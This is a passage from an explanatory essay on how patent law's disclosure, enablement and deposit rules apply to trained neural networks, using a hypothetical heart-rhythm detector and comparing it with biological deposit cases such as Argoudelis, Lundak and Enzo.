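*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about medical AI generally. Minor variations in training can change the prediction for an individual patient even when the networks' overall performance is statistically indistinguishable. When two heart detectors disagree, one of them is wrong, and if they are equally accurate, each is wrong in half of those cases.

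### Language models trained more than once

Repeating the training of a large language model is expensive, so most studies have used small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds of the same size, but the networks agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two networks choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two of the largest networks were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

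The models were weak by current standards, and networks that get many questions wrong have more room to disagree. There is some evidence that larger models end up agreeing more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to the next word. The predictions first converged, then diverged sharply. The larger models slowly converged again later in training, but the smaller ones never did.

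Studies of larger models mostly repeat only the later training stages. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a model with 35 billion weights learned to carry out machine-learning tasks by trial and error. Three training runs started from the same model and differed only in the order of tasks and the random choices made while attempting them. Their success rates were 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%, which are equivalent for most purposes.

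*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much less stability when researchers adapted a language model by further training. Its test had 1,000 questions, which alone gives a margin of error of 3.4 points, but the variation from changing the seed was roughly twice that. An engineer who followed the recipe perfectly could have got a noticeably worse model and blamed the description. A company therefore has to run its own recipe several times to find out whether it is stable.

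Behaviour that the developer did not train for can vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers gave small language models further training and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Some runs fail. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with an ordinary recipe and different seeds. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

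### The rule that an example need not be exactly repeatable

European patent law dealt with variable results long before neural networks became common. In T 281/86, Unilever had applied for a patent on DNA for making the precursors of thaumatin, a sweet-tasting protein. One example described how to make pUR 100, a plasmid (a ring of DNA) from which the inventors made the others. According to the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.2 dated 27 January 1988* (1989), the examiners refused the application because a reader who followed the example would probably get a slightly different plasmid, and Unilever had not disclosed the complete sequence of the original.

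The board agreed that the plasmid would differ but set the refusal aside. It held that Article 83 does not require an example to be exactly repeatable, and that variations in a material used along the way do not matter "provided the claimed process reliably leads to the desired product". Any of the variants would have worked equally well in the later steps. The board remarked that yield and quality always vary somewhat in chemistry experiments, and that this is irrelevant unless the invention requires particular characteristics. The European Patent Office's *Repeatability* (2019), a chapter of its case law book, lists this decision and six others.

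The parallel with neural networks is useful but incomplete. Unilever did not claim pUR 100 itself, and it defined the DNA it did claim by exact sequences. The variation was in an intermediate material and did not reach the final product. With a neural network, the variation is in the final product, so the outcome depends on how the claim defines that product. If the claim calls for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a reader whose weights differ from the company's still has the desired product.

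The process must also work reliably, but the board did not specify a required success rate. The recipe that failed for three of eight seeds would be a good test case. If its true success rate is five in eight, an engineer has about a 95% chance of getting at least one good network in three runs, and can tell immediately from the score which runs failed. For a network that takes as little computation to train as the heart detector, repeating the training would probably not be an undue burden, and the court in *Wands* accepted similar screening of antibodies. For a model that takes months to train, one failure could be unacceptable. The board had accepted Unilever's account of the later steps because there was no evidence against it, so an opponent who repeats the company's recipe and reports the failures would be in a stronger position than the examiners were.

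### Which reproduction each claim needs

The weights claim covers only a network with the listed weights. An engineer can load those weights without repeating the training, so the unpredictability of training affects only infringement. A competitor who repeats the published recipe in the ordinary way, even with the company's seed, gets different weights and does not infringe this claim. If both used bit-exact software and the same seed, the competitor would get the listed weights without copying them and would infringe.

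The recipe claim requires only that the recipe reliably gives a working detector, not that it gives the same weights or the same behaviour each time. This is the situation that T 281/86 fits best.

The architecture claim requires the same performance, defined as at least 95% accuracy on the test set. Because accuracy varies between seeds, some runs will fall below this threshold. Suppose the company trains twenty networks, and their accuracy averages 95.3% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The threshold is then 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and about 93% of runs should reach it if the scores are normally distributed. The company can therefore make the claim safer by basing the threshold on a series of runs rather than on its best network.

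The result claim also covers networks of any design that reach the same performance, so even a recipe that produced the same network every time for one architecture would not disclose enough to support it.

A company might want to protect its detector's particular pattern of answers, not just its score. It could claim "a network that gives the same diagnosis as the network in the annex on at least 99% of heart recordings". The two networks could then disagree on at most 1,000 of 100,000 recordings. If both are 95% accurate, they must share at least 4,500 of their 5,000 errors. If retrained networks disagree on 2,000 to 4,000 recordings, the recipe will not usually produce one that meets the claim. The listed weights would still provide one example, but the company would be claiming every network that behaves the same way while teaching the reader to make only that one. The fluctuations that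 T 281/86 excused would count against the company here, because the claim requires the characteristic that fluctuates. Under the Enlarged Board's decision G 1/03, failure to achieve an effect stated in the claim makes the disclosure insufficient.

Claims to performance on inputs unlike the training data have the same weakness. Suppose the company claims a detector that is also 95% accurate on smartwatch recordings, although it trained only on hospital ones. Perhaps only some seeds give such a network. If one run in five succeeds and the specification includes a smartwatch test, an engineer can train networks until one passes. Without that test, the engineer cannot tell which network to keep. The company would do better to add smartwatch recordings to the training data before filing and report how many of its runs reach the claimed accuracy on them.

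## Publishing or depositing the weights

An engineer who has the weights, architecture and running code of the company's detector can use it without training anything. The weights can't be used alone because the file is one long list of numbers. The engineer also needs the architecture to know which connection each number belongs to, and the code, or enough detail to write it, to turn a recording into a diagnosis.

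Stored at four bytes each, 5 million weights take up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few phone photographs. Printed at 500 numbers a page, they would fill 10,000 pages, and each number would need nine significant digits for a reader to recover it exactly. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but would fill 2 billion printed pages.

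According to WIPO, many patent offices already require applications that disclose a DNA or protein sequence to include a machine-readable listing in a standard format, and Spain lets applicants cite a sequence in a public database by its access and version numbers. There is no such standard for weights, but 20 megabytes is a manageable size for an annex. The EPO does not accept a program listing as the only disclosure of an invention, so the heart company should also describe its architecture in words and diagrams.

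### Living material that words could not describe

Inventors who worked with microbes faced a similar problem. *Application of Alexander D. Argoudelis* (1970), known as *In re Argoudelis*, was decided by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor. Argoudelis and three colleagues had discovered a microbe that produces two new antibiotics. Everyone agreed that a skilled person who had the microbe could make the antibiotics from the specification without any experimentation. But the inventors could not explain how to find the microbe again. The court noted that they could only have described a search like their own, which might succeed quickly, after a very long time, or never.

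About three months before filing, the inventors had sent samples of the microbe to a Department of Agriculture collection in Peoria, Illinois, with instructions not to distribute them until a patent issued. The patent office rejected the claims because the public could not obtain the microbe on the filing date. The court reversed because other inventors could keep their work secret until they had a patent, and it saw no reason to treat microbiologists worse. Judge Baldwin, who agreed with the result, added that disclosure must show at filing that the inventor has completed the invention, and must give the public something in return when the patent issues. A deposit that stays closed until the patent issues can meet both requirements.

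An inventor who wanted patents in many countries might still have had to make many deposits. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 solved this by requiring each member country to recognise a single deposit with any approved collection. According to WIPO's *Budapest System*, applicants now use the treaty to deposit cells and other biological materials as well as microbes.

The Federal Circuit's *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985) concerned when a deposit must be made. Lundak, a professor at the University of California, had developed a human cell line for making antibodies. The specification spent twelve pages on the procedure, but the result depended largely on chance, since only one of about 50 flasks produced cells that grew in the medium Lundak wanted. Lundak filed in March 1981, apparently believing that the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a recognised depository, already had a sample. The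 ATCC received one seven days after the filing. The patent office ruled that the deposit came too late, but the court disagreed, because Lundak and colleagues had the cells at filing, the office could have asked for a sample, and the public would get access when the patent was granted.

Lundak's main claim reads, in full, "An immortal B-cell line WI-L2-729HF2". It closely resembles the weights claim because it names one particular thing, and the reader learns exactly what that thing is by obtaining a copy. The EPO (1987) reprinted similar claims from a rabies vaccine application, one of which covers a virus strain that the applicant identified by its deposit number in a Prague collection.

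US law remained unclear on whether a deposit could also satisfy the written description requirement. The patent in the Federal Circuit's *Enzo Biochem, Inc. v. Gen-Probe Incorporated* (2002) covered pieces of DNA for detecting gonorrhoea. Enzo had deposited three pieces that bound to the gonorrhoea bacterium more than fifty times as readily as to a close relative that makes gonorrhoea difficult to detect. Enzo did not know their sequences when it filed in 1986. Sequencing was then so slow that, by the patent's estimate, 3,000 scientists would have needed a month to sequence one strain of each bacterium. The court first ruled that a deposit could not count as a description, but reversed itself on rehearing. It held that referring to a public deposit adequately describes the deposited material when that material "is not otherwise available in written form".

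### The rules for biological deposits

US applicants may make a deposit before or after filing, until they pay the fee for issuing the patent. The USPTO's *Time of Making an Original Deposit*, part of the examiners' manual, adds that the original application must specifically identify the material. If the deposit comes after filing, someone in a position to know must confirm that it is the material identified in the application. An owner cannot make a first deposit after the patent issues. Europe requires the deposit by the filing date, so an inventor who wants patents in both places has to meet the European deadline.

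A US applicant who deposits biological material must irrevocably lift all restrictions on public access when the patent is granted. The one exception, according to the USPTO's *Furnishing of Samples*, is that the depositor may insist on written, dated requests and on being told who received a sample. In Europe, according to IPWatchdog's *Biological Deposits in Patent Applications*, anyone can request a sample once the application is published, usually well before grant. Requesters may use it only for experiments and may not pass it on while the rights last. The applicant can also restrict samples to an independent expert until grant, or for 20 years from filing if the application fails.

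The depository must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. IPWatchdog gives a typical ATCC fee of $2,500 in 2024. If the depository can no longer supply samples, the owner must replace the deposit diligently. Otherwise, according to the USPTO's *After a Patent Has Issued*, the office will treat the patent as if no deposit had been made.

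A deposit supplements the written text but does not replace it. In T 418/89, a European case that WIPO summarises, the patent owner deposited cells that made antibodies. The antibodies did not have the characteristics stated in the claims, and a reader could obtain them only after repeated requests to the depository and with more sophisticated techniques than the depository recommended. The board found the disclosure insufficient. A company that deposited a network scoring 91% when its patent stated 95% could expect the same result.

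### Proposals to deposit models

Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal proposed a deposit scheme for AI in May 2025. The applicant would give the patent office the weights, a cleaned-up copy of the training data or a runnable "black box", in strict confidence. Examiners, or accredited auditors who had signed non-disclosure agreements, would use these to reproduce the invention. The applicant would also record a hash of each file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if they change.

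Another of their options would keep the weights from the examiner too. The applicant would publish only the hash and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it. The heart company could use the proof to show that a network whose weights match the hash classified 9,500 of 10,000 recordings correctly.

Bonadio and colleagues were mainly considering inventions made with AI's help, such as a drug that a model suggested. The case for a deposit is weak for such inventions, because a chemist can make the drug from its formula without the model. It is stronger when the network itself is the invention.

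A public scheme would extend the rules for depositing biological material. The company would deposit its weights and the code to run them with an independent repository, which would keep them closed until the patent issued and then let anyone download them. SCL's *UK government issues response to call for views on AI & IP* reported that the government had undertaken to study the feasibility, costs and benefits of a deposit system for training data. Mewburn Ellis' *Intellectual property and artificial intelligence in the UK* traces the idea to practical and commercial worries about disclosing such data. The plan did not cover weights. For the heart detector, a data deposit would be more useful to the recipe claim, whose weak point is the reader's access to the recordings, but patient privacy might well rule out a public deposit.

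No patent office appears to run a deposit scheme for trained networks in 2026. The USPTO's *Deposit of Biological Material*, last modified in March 2026, states that the office "does not currently contemplate" accepting a deposit of anything that cannot replicate itself, directly or indirectly, though an applicant may argue for an exception. Rule 31 of the European Patent Convention's implementing regulations covers only biological material. WIPO's 2022 study discusses biological deposits at length, but its chapter on AI does not mention depositing a model.

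Relying on a deposit alone would therefore be risky, because the company could not add the weights after filing if an examiner refused to recognise the deposit. A company that wants to claim the weights should include them in the application itself.

### How far a file resembles a culture

The self-replication rule makes practical sense for biology because a depository has to supply samples for decades, and its staff can keep growing more of a living culture. Seeds need a growing season to multiply, and the ATCC requires at least 625 of them. A file is better suited to supplying samples because copying neither uses it up nor alters it, whereas cultures can become contaminated or lose the property that made them useful. If the specification included the file's hash, usually 64 characters, anyone could check that a download matched the original exactly. That is better evidence than a witness's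 statement that two cell samples are the same. A file cannot copy itself without a computer, but the US rules already accept viruses and plasmids, which cannot multiply without a host.

In 30 years, however, the file may be intact while the programs and chips that ran it have disappeared. Depositories test whether a culture still grows, and a repository for networks would need a similar check. The company could include 100 sample recordings with the network's output for each, so that the repository could periodically run the file and compare the results. A plain description of the arithmetic would also help, since a future engineer could write a new program from it.

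The larger difference is that inventors deposited microbes because they could not adequately describe them in writing, whereas a network's weights are already written down. Enzo did not know its sequences, but the heart company can list every weight, so the reasoning in *Enzo* does not really fit. To allow a deposit, a court would have to accept size alone as a reason, which would be difficult to justify for 20 megabytes and much easier for two terabytes.

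The comparison with *Argoudelis* works better when the training recipe is unreliable. If training rarely produces a good network, a reader following the recipe still has to search for one, much as they would with a description of soil sampling. If training works reliably, a claim that covers any resulting network does not need a deposit. The USPTO's *Need or Opportunity to Make a Deposit* does not require applicants to deposit material that others can make without undue experimentation.

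Depositing a starting material could sometimes be more useful than depositing the finished product. The USPTO's manual gives the example of a plant with a proprietary gene at a specific place in its DNA. The inventor need not deposit the plant if a deposit of something carrying the gene, along with the specification, lets others make the plant. Many developers start from a pretrained general network and adapt it to their task. If the heart company did this, it could deposit the general network and describe the adaptation. Readers could then make their own detectors, and the supplier could not undermine the patent by withdrawing its network.

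### Getting around a weights claim

A deposited file describes one network, so a company that claims a wider class of networks has to describe that class as well. In *Enzo*, some claims covered three deposited pieces of DNA and their fragments and mutated versions. Enzo's expert accepted that the mutated versions were "astronomical" in number but said that Enzo needed such broad claims because a copyist could otherwise avoid infringement by changing the sequence slightly. The Federal Circuit sent the question back to the trial court to decide whether the deposits described the wider classes.

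Changing a network slightly is even easier than changing DNA. A competitor can download the file and continue the training, which is called fine-tuning. One pass through 2,000 of the competitor's own recordings, in batches of 100, takes 20 updates, or 0.02% of the 100,000 in the original training. Even the first update shifts nearly every weight a little. The resulting detector performs almost identically, but nearly 5 million of its weights are different, so the weights claim does not literally cover it. Storing the weights with fewer digits would also put the copy outside the literal claim.

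A court might treat 20 updates as a trivial variation and extend the claim to cover the altered network, although this becomes less likely if the competitor trains for longer on data from new patients. The competitor also has to load and run the listed network before altering it, and that alone would probably infringe. But the owner may never find out, and the competitor could do that work in a country where the owner has no patent.

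The company could broaden its claim to cover the listed weights "or any network obtained from them by further training". But with enough further training, the same architecture could become a detector of something else, which the company has not described. A limit of 1,000 further updates would keep the class close to the disclosed example, but a competitor could avoid the claim by making 1,001 updates.

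Measuring similarity may work better than counting updates. Separate training runs usually end in distinct solutions, so a rival whose weights are very close to the listed ones almost certainly started from the company's file. The company could therefore claim all networks whose weights differ from the listed ones by less than a stated amount after an engineer matches up the hidden units. It would need evidence that networks within that distance still detect atrial fibrillation, so it should first test a range of altered copies and report their accuracy.

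Wording of this kind would not stop a competitor from using the published detector to train another network. The competitor could collect unlabelled heart recordings, have the detector label them, and train a network with a different architecture on the results. A computer running the detector could label in an afternoon what would take a cardiologist nearly two years. The new network would have learned from the original but would share neither its weights nor its architecture.

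### Confidential deposit and the public's share

A confidential deposit would help an examiner. WIPO notes that patent offices usually have no laboratory for checking whether a deposited microbe is what the applicant says it is. But an examiner could check the heart detector with only a computer and the 10,000 test recordings. A two-terabyte model would be harder to check, since just loading it would take at least 20 processors with 100 gigabytes of memory each.

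Keeping the weights confidential would depart from the deposit law that the proposal borrows from. Bonadio and colleagues compare their scheme to biological deposits in plant patents. The USPTO's manual says that plant patents need no deposit, and when other US patents rely on one, the public gets access at grant. In *Argoudelis*, the court accepted secrecy only until grant. In *Enzo*, the court wrote that "the public must receive meaningful disclosure" in exchange for the patent. If the weights stayed confidential at the patent office, a reader could not use them during the patent's term or after it, and the company would be in much the same position as White, whose machine-tool patent relied on a secret program.

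Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem. At least for a claim to the network itself, Bonadio and colleagues seem wrong that these proofs "would satisfy statutory enablement and best-mode requirements" while keeping the model secret. A proof could convince a reader that the company has a network that scores 95%, but it would not show the reader how to make one, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the weights. It also does little to meet the written description requirement, because *Enzo* held that an inventor who can prove possession must still describe the invention.

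A confidential file or a proof could still be useful as evidence. In Europe, the applicant has to make a technical effect credible, and a test that the examiner had repeated would be more convincing than a result stated in the text. Including the file's hash in the original application could also help settle a later dispute about which version of the network the company had tested. But the specification would have to teach the invention another way, such as by giving a complete recipe with obtainable data.

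### Why companies keep weights secret

A trade secret can last indefinitely, but anyone may use deposited material commercially once the patent expires. IPWatchdog advises biotechnology companies to consider this before making a deposit. It also warns that competitors may freely use deposited material that the granted claims do not cover. Secrecy is even more attractive for a network, because a patent gives weak protection against fine-tuning. A company that runs its detector on its own servers and returns only a diagnosis never has to give anyone the weights. The weights are harder to keep secret if the detector runs inside a smartwatch, because a determined competitor may be able to extract the file.

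Timing can also work against disclosure. IPWatchdog points out that a biotechnology company may file before it has settled on its commercial product, and can end up with claims to material it never sells. A company that retrains its detector every year would have the same problem if it claimed specific weights, because it might be selling a network with entirely different weights by the time the patent issued. The published file would also count as prior art against the company's later patent applications.

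Bonadio and colleagues fear that strict disclosure rules would lead inventors to choose secrecy over patents, leaving the public with less. The concern is reasonable, but it matters mainly if patent offices demand weights from every applicant, and none does. The heart company could patent a new architecture or training method, describe it fully and keep its weights private. It would have to reveal them only if it claimed that exact network, and there seems little reason for the public to grant exclusive rights over a particular set of numbers it never receives.

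A deposit system on the US biological model would also protect a company's secrets better than the current alternative of putting the weights in an annex. An annex becomes public when the application does, typically 18 months after filing, even if the patent office later refuses the patent. A deposited file could stay closed until the company knew that it would get its patent, so the weights would stay secret if the office refused the application. This advantage would be smaller in Europe, where access to a deposit begins at publication. A company there would have to rely on the rule that limits samples to an independent expert, and a leaked copy of a 20-megabyte file could spread much faster than a biological culture.

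## Whether a patent has to explain how the invention works

US courts have accepted for more than a century that inventors can patent things they do not understand. An engineer who downloads the heart detector's weights can diagnose patients without knowing how the network distinguishes atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, and the company that trained it may not know either.

### Patents on things the inventor did not understand

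The classic statement of the rule is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911). Arthur Grant had patented a rubber carriage tire held in a flared metal channel by two wires. A tire cemented to its rim was rigid, and blows from the side soon destroyed it. The patent's owner said Grant's tire could tip slightly under such a blow and then settle back. Diamond Rubber, which sold the same tire, replied that the tire did not tip, that the patent never mentioned tipping, and that Grant had not known about it.

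The Court found that the tire did tip and upheld the patent. It wrote that an inventor may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and the result". The patent must teach readers how to put the invention into practice and must not leave them "a puzzle for invention or experiment to solve", but the inventor need not be able to state the scientific principles behind it. The Court also doubted that Grant had been ignorant of those principles, and admitted that its discussion might be broader than the case required.

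Later courts turned the remark into settled law. *Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore, 2019) describes *In re Cortright* (1999), a case about Bag Balm, an ointment sold since 1899 for cows' irritated udders. The inventor found that it regrew hair on bald people. The patent office rejected the claim, but the Federal Circuit held that an inventor need not know "how or why the invention works". The patent, issued in 2000, gives instructions on how much ointment to apply and when to expect results, but its explanation of the cause is only a guess.

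One reason for the rule is fairness. In *Diamond Rubber*, the Court thought it could be a great injustice to take away a successful inventor's patent after speculating about what the inventor had understood. Another is that a duty to explain could delay filing while inventors did more research, or persuade them to keep the invention secret, so the public would learn about it later or not at all.

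### What the inventor still has to prove

Joseph Newman applied to patent an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input", which the patent office called a perpetual motion machine. An expert appointed by the trial court found no evidence for Newman's theory of "gyroscopic" particles, but recommended a patent because several laboratories' tests seemed to show that the machine worked. The National Bureau of Standards then tested it and measured an efficiency of 27% to 77%, when the claims required more than 100%. Newman lost in the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), even though *Cortright* took its words about how or why an invention works from that opinion. According to the treatise chapter *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability*, the claims failed because the device did not do what Newman claimed.

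A patent can therefore be valid without a theory of how the invention works, but not if the claimed result is false. Without a theory, an applicant usually has to rely more on test results, especially if the claimed result is hard to believe. Even the Japan Patent Office (JPO), which asks for a link between a model's input and output, accepts good test results in place of an explanation.

In the later case *Union Carbide v. Shell*, the Federal Circuit held that a patent owner suing for infringement must still prove, despite this rule, that the accused product or process has every feature in the claim. If a claim describes what happens inside the invention, the owner has to show that the same thing happens inside the competitor's version.

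### Five abilities that a disclosure can give

The table separates the things a reader might be able to do after reading a patent, using the heart detector as an example.

| Ability | What the reader can do | Does US or European law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Obtain a network that the claim covers | Yes |
| Use | Prepare a recording, run the network and interpret its output | Yes |
| Predict | Judge in advance whether an untested network will work, or how the network will respond to an unfamiliar kind of recording | Not in itself, but it can support a broad claim |
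| Modify | Adapt the network, for example to smartwatch recordings, and keep it working | Only for versions that the patent claims |
| Explain | Say why the network classified a recording as it did | No |

A disclosure can give some of these abilities without the others. The listed weights let an engineer make and use the detector, and further training lets the engineer modify it, even if nobody can explain the detector's decisions. A cardiology textbook explains why an irregular rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation, but it does not provide a network. The Bag Balm patent shows anyone how to use the ointment but gives little help in predicting whether a similar chemical would also grow hair.

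Predicting a network's average accuracy is different from predicting its output in a particular case. A claim to networks with at least 95% accuracy requires the reader to be able to produce networks that reach that average, but not to predict what a network will output for a particular patient. If it did require that, few trained networks could be patented, because the usual way to find out a network's output is to run it.

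Türkiye's patent office went well beyond this and expected designers to understand their networks' predictions, but a US examiner could not refuse a patent solely because the designers lacked that understanding.

### Should AI patents disclose more?

*Enabling Artificial Intelligence* (Robinson, 2022) argues that patents should not have to explain how the invention works. The existing enablement test already adjusts to the technology, because it depends on how much experimentation a skilled reader needs and limits the claims to what the specification supports. Courts and examiners rarely reject patents for lack of enablement. A stricter rule would make applications more expensive and could discourage companies from filing them. Robinson also doubts that the extra text would teach anyone much, because engineers seldom read patents, and some avoid competitors' patents to reduce their litigation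 risk.

Rejections may be rare only because of what examiners look for, so their rarity is weaker evidence than it seems. *Examining Patent Disclosures*, an article on Stanford Law School's website, finds that disclosure objections mostly concern claims that go beyond the evidence. Scientific reviewers also question the evidence itself, such as the method or the data analysis. Suppose each heart patient gave two recordings, and the company put one in the training data and the other in the test set. The network could learn to recognise patients instead of their disease, and the 95% would then be too high. A scientific reviewer would probably ask how the company had divided the recordings, but an examiner who compares only the claim with the reported figure would not.

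Robinson also cites a litigation study showing that courts invalidated computer and electronics patents for lack of enablement more often than patents in traditional fields such as chemistry and mechanics. Robinson wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Amgen* and before the European boards revoked the steel and waste patents. These rulings make it harder to call the requirement easy to satisfy, but they support Robinson's main recommendation because the judges applied the ordinary tests to broad claims and black boxes.

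Ebrahim's 2019 draft article, *Patenting Deep Learning*, proposes a different disclosure requirement for deep learning. A patent on an industrial process can list the steps that lead to a final product. A trained network has no such end point, because each new input gives a new output and the same model may serve several purposes. Ebrahim therefore wants the USPTO to require inventors to disclose the interplay between the input, the black box and the output, as a sign that they control what they claim. Bonadio and colleagues also quote Ebrahim as saying that the difficulty of replicating an AI system's results "profoundly" challenges disclosure theory.

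This argument is strongest for a network given inputs unlike its training data, since a reader can learn little from a description of the training about how the network will handle them. But producing new outputs is not unusual. A pocket calculator gives a new answer for every sum, and nobody expects its patent to list the answers. Ebrahim also goes too far in arguing that nobody can describe a trained model in a method claim because its exact output for a given input is unknown. Once the weights are fixed, anyone who has them can calculate the output, apart from small rounding effects, but nobody has a reliable way to predict it without running the network.

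An "interplay" requirement would also be hard to apply. If it means explaining why the inputs are relevant to the output, the company can meet it with two sentences about irregular heartbeats, the kind of explanation Japan and Korea already accept. If it means explaining how the 5 million weights combine those inputs, hardly any applicant could comply.

Seymore would leave the legal minimum for disclosure as it is but let inventors who explain how their inventions work obtain broader claims. Under current law, a patent may be a "cookbook recipe" that lets others copy the invention but not understand it. This matters little for a paper clip, because anyone can see how it works, but inspecting a chemical or drug does not show why it works. Researchers who know how a drug works can design safer or more effective versions. Finding out may require experiments on the patented drug, for which they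 may need a licence, although owners rarely sue academics.

A trained network fits awkwardly into this scheme. If the company publishes its weights, a reader can inspect every part of the detector, much like the wire of a paper clip, and still not see how it works. The company might have to do expensive research to find out. Disclosing the explanation could also create prior art against the company's own later improvements, although it would stop rivals from patenting them too. An optional scheme at least avoids penalising a company that finds no explanation. Some of the reward Seymore proposed now exists, because the Supreme Court said in *Amgen* that a "general quality" shared by a class can support a claim to the whole class.

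### Can a heatmap count as disclosure?

Bonadio and colleagues suggest ways to explain a network without revealing its weights. A company could train a surrogate, a simpler program such as a decision tree that imitates the network's answers. It could publish a heatmap of the parts of a recording that most influenced a diagnosis, or show how a small change to the input would reverse the diagnosis. They argue that a few such examples would satisfy the enablement requirement by demonstrating the invention's "causal logic", even if the model stayed secret.

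Explaining a network's result does not teach a reader to make the network. A heatmap might show that the detector relied on the gap between two heartbeats, which could help a cardiologist decide whether to trust the result. It does not give an engineer the weights, the recordings or the training procedure. Under the how-or-why rule, the company did not have to explain the detector's results, and doing so does not excuse it from teaching the reader to make the network.

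A surrogate comes closer, because it is a working program. Suppose the company's network is wrong on 5% of the test recordings, and the company publishes a decision tree that gives the same diagnosis as the network on 90% of them. The tree's accuracy is then between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if the network is right on every recording where the two disagree, because the tree is wrong on those 10% and also repeats the network's errors on another 5%. It is 95% if the tree corrects all the network's errors, because the tree is then wrong only on the other 5% where they disagree. Even at 95%, the reader has a decision tree, and all four of the company's claims cover neural networks.

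Explanations can still be useful in a patent that also discloses how to make the network. In the steel case, evidence of which inputs influence the predictions would have helped show that the patent listed the important measurements, if the owner had included it at filing. Explanations may also help show that a technical effect is credible or that an input is related to an output.

### Does a broad claim need a theory?

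The how-or-why rule seems to conflict with the rulings on broad claims. Nobody can test every member of a large class, so the inventor needs a reason to believe that the untested members will work. The "general quality" from *Amgen* would supply one, but it seems the inventor must know something about why the invention works to know that a quality makes every member work. On this argument, an inventor can patent a single thing without understanding it, but needs more understanding the more the patent claims.

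In Seymore's main example, an inventor cures stomach ulcers with penicillin without knowing why it works, and writes three separate claims covering treatment with penicillin, with any penam (the group of antibiotics that includes penicillin), and with any beta-lactam (a larger family with thousands of members). Seymore thinks only the penicillin claim would survive, because one success gives little reason to expect others. If the inventor then discovers that a bacterium causes the ulcers and that penicillin disrupts the building of its cell wall, a reader has good reason to expect other penams to work too. The inventor could then plausibly obtain the whole penam claim and some of the beta-lactam claim.

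A claim can fail even when it covers a small class. In *In re Soll* (1938), which Seymore also cites, the claim covered only four compounds, and the inventor had an example of one. The court rejected the claim because nothing in the patent or the field suggested that the other three would react in the same way.

*Diamond Rubber* offers less support than it seems to for tying a patent's scope to the inventor's understanding. Grant's claims were so narrow that both sides treated them as limited to the exact tire in the drawings, and the Court wrote that the law gives each invention a "proportionate dominion". The Court meant proportionate to the advance over earlier inventions.

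Several broad claims have succeeded when the theory was in textbooks but not in the patent. A paper clip patent can cover clips of every size and material without discussing physics, because readers can look up Hooke's law, *F* = −*kX*, in which *F* is the force, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *X* the distance it moves. If a clip has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a stack of paper forces it open by 2 millimetres, it pushes back with 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 newtons. A reader can therefore calculate how well an untested clip will grip. Robinson cites *Spectra-Physics v. Coherent* (1987) for the general principle that one example can enable a broad claim where results are predictable.

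*Wands* is a better counterexample. The inventors had a procedure that reliably led to a qualifying antibody, but no theory for predicting which cell lines would produce one. *Herschler*, the DMSO case, supports the same point on written description, because the court did not require an explanation of how DMSO carries steroids through the skin.

A patent does not have to disclose everything it covers. Masur and Ouellette (2025), in *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law*, point out that most patents also cover devices that add something to the invention, so their scope is effectively infinite and nobody could disclose all of it. A claim to the sloping hinge covers a hinge with a lamp attached, even though the inventor never thought of lamps. The patent can leave out the lamp as long as the lamp, like the length of the mouse's tail in *Regeneron*, has nothing to do with whether the invention works.

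Nor is a theory always enough, since *Ariad* and *Regeneron* both went against inventors who understood the benefit of what they claimed.

The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. For the features that affect whether an invention works, the inventor has to tell readers how to make untested versions and give them grounds to expect those versions to work. A theory can provide those grounds, but so can common knowledge, a reliable procedure or enough test results. After *Amgen*, a reliable procedure alone is the riskiest of these when the patent claims a very large class.

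For neural networks, test results are the most promising substitute for an explanation of how the invention works, because engineers can train many networks. Suppose the company trains 120 networks of different designs with its disclosed recipe. All eighty designs that take in at least three seconds of the recording at once reach 95% accuracy, and none of the forty that take in less do. If the company picked the eighty at random from a defined range of designs, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the designs in that range would fail (if 3.7% failed, the chance of eighty successes in a row would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5%). A claim to networks in that range, trained with that recipe, would have good support even if nobody knew why three seconds mattered.

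An explanation would let engineers apply the finding to cases the company had not tested. At 60 beats a minute, three seconds contain three beats, the minimum for comparing two intervals. If that is why three seconds are enough, an engineer could predict that 1.5 seconds would be enough for an infant whose heart beats 120 times a minute. The test results alone would not justify that prediction.

The result claim covers future designs, which no sample could include. A theory of what every successful detector must do might apply to them, but as in *Ariad*, a theory alone would probably not save the claim.

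The company should also consider how it would prove infringement. If its claim requires a network to take in at least three seconds of the recording, an expert can check whether a rival's design does so. If the claim instead requires a network that "compares the intervals between heartbeats", then under *Union Carbide* the company would have to prove that the rival's weights do this. It would need to explain the inner workings of a network it did not train, although it did not have to explain how its own network works to get the patent.

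## How much architecture, data and weights reveal about learned behaviour

How much readers can work out about a network's behaviour depends on which parts of the network a patent discloses, though the patent does not have to let them predict or explain that behaviour. Researchers who had every part of a network, and could compare its behaviour with their expectations, have partly measured how much those parts reveal.

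### One architecture, several methods

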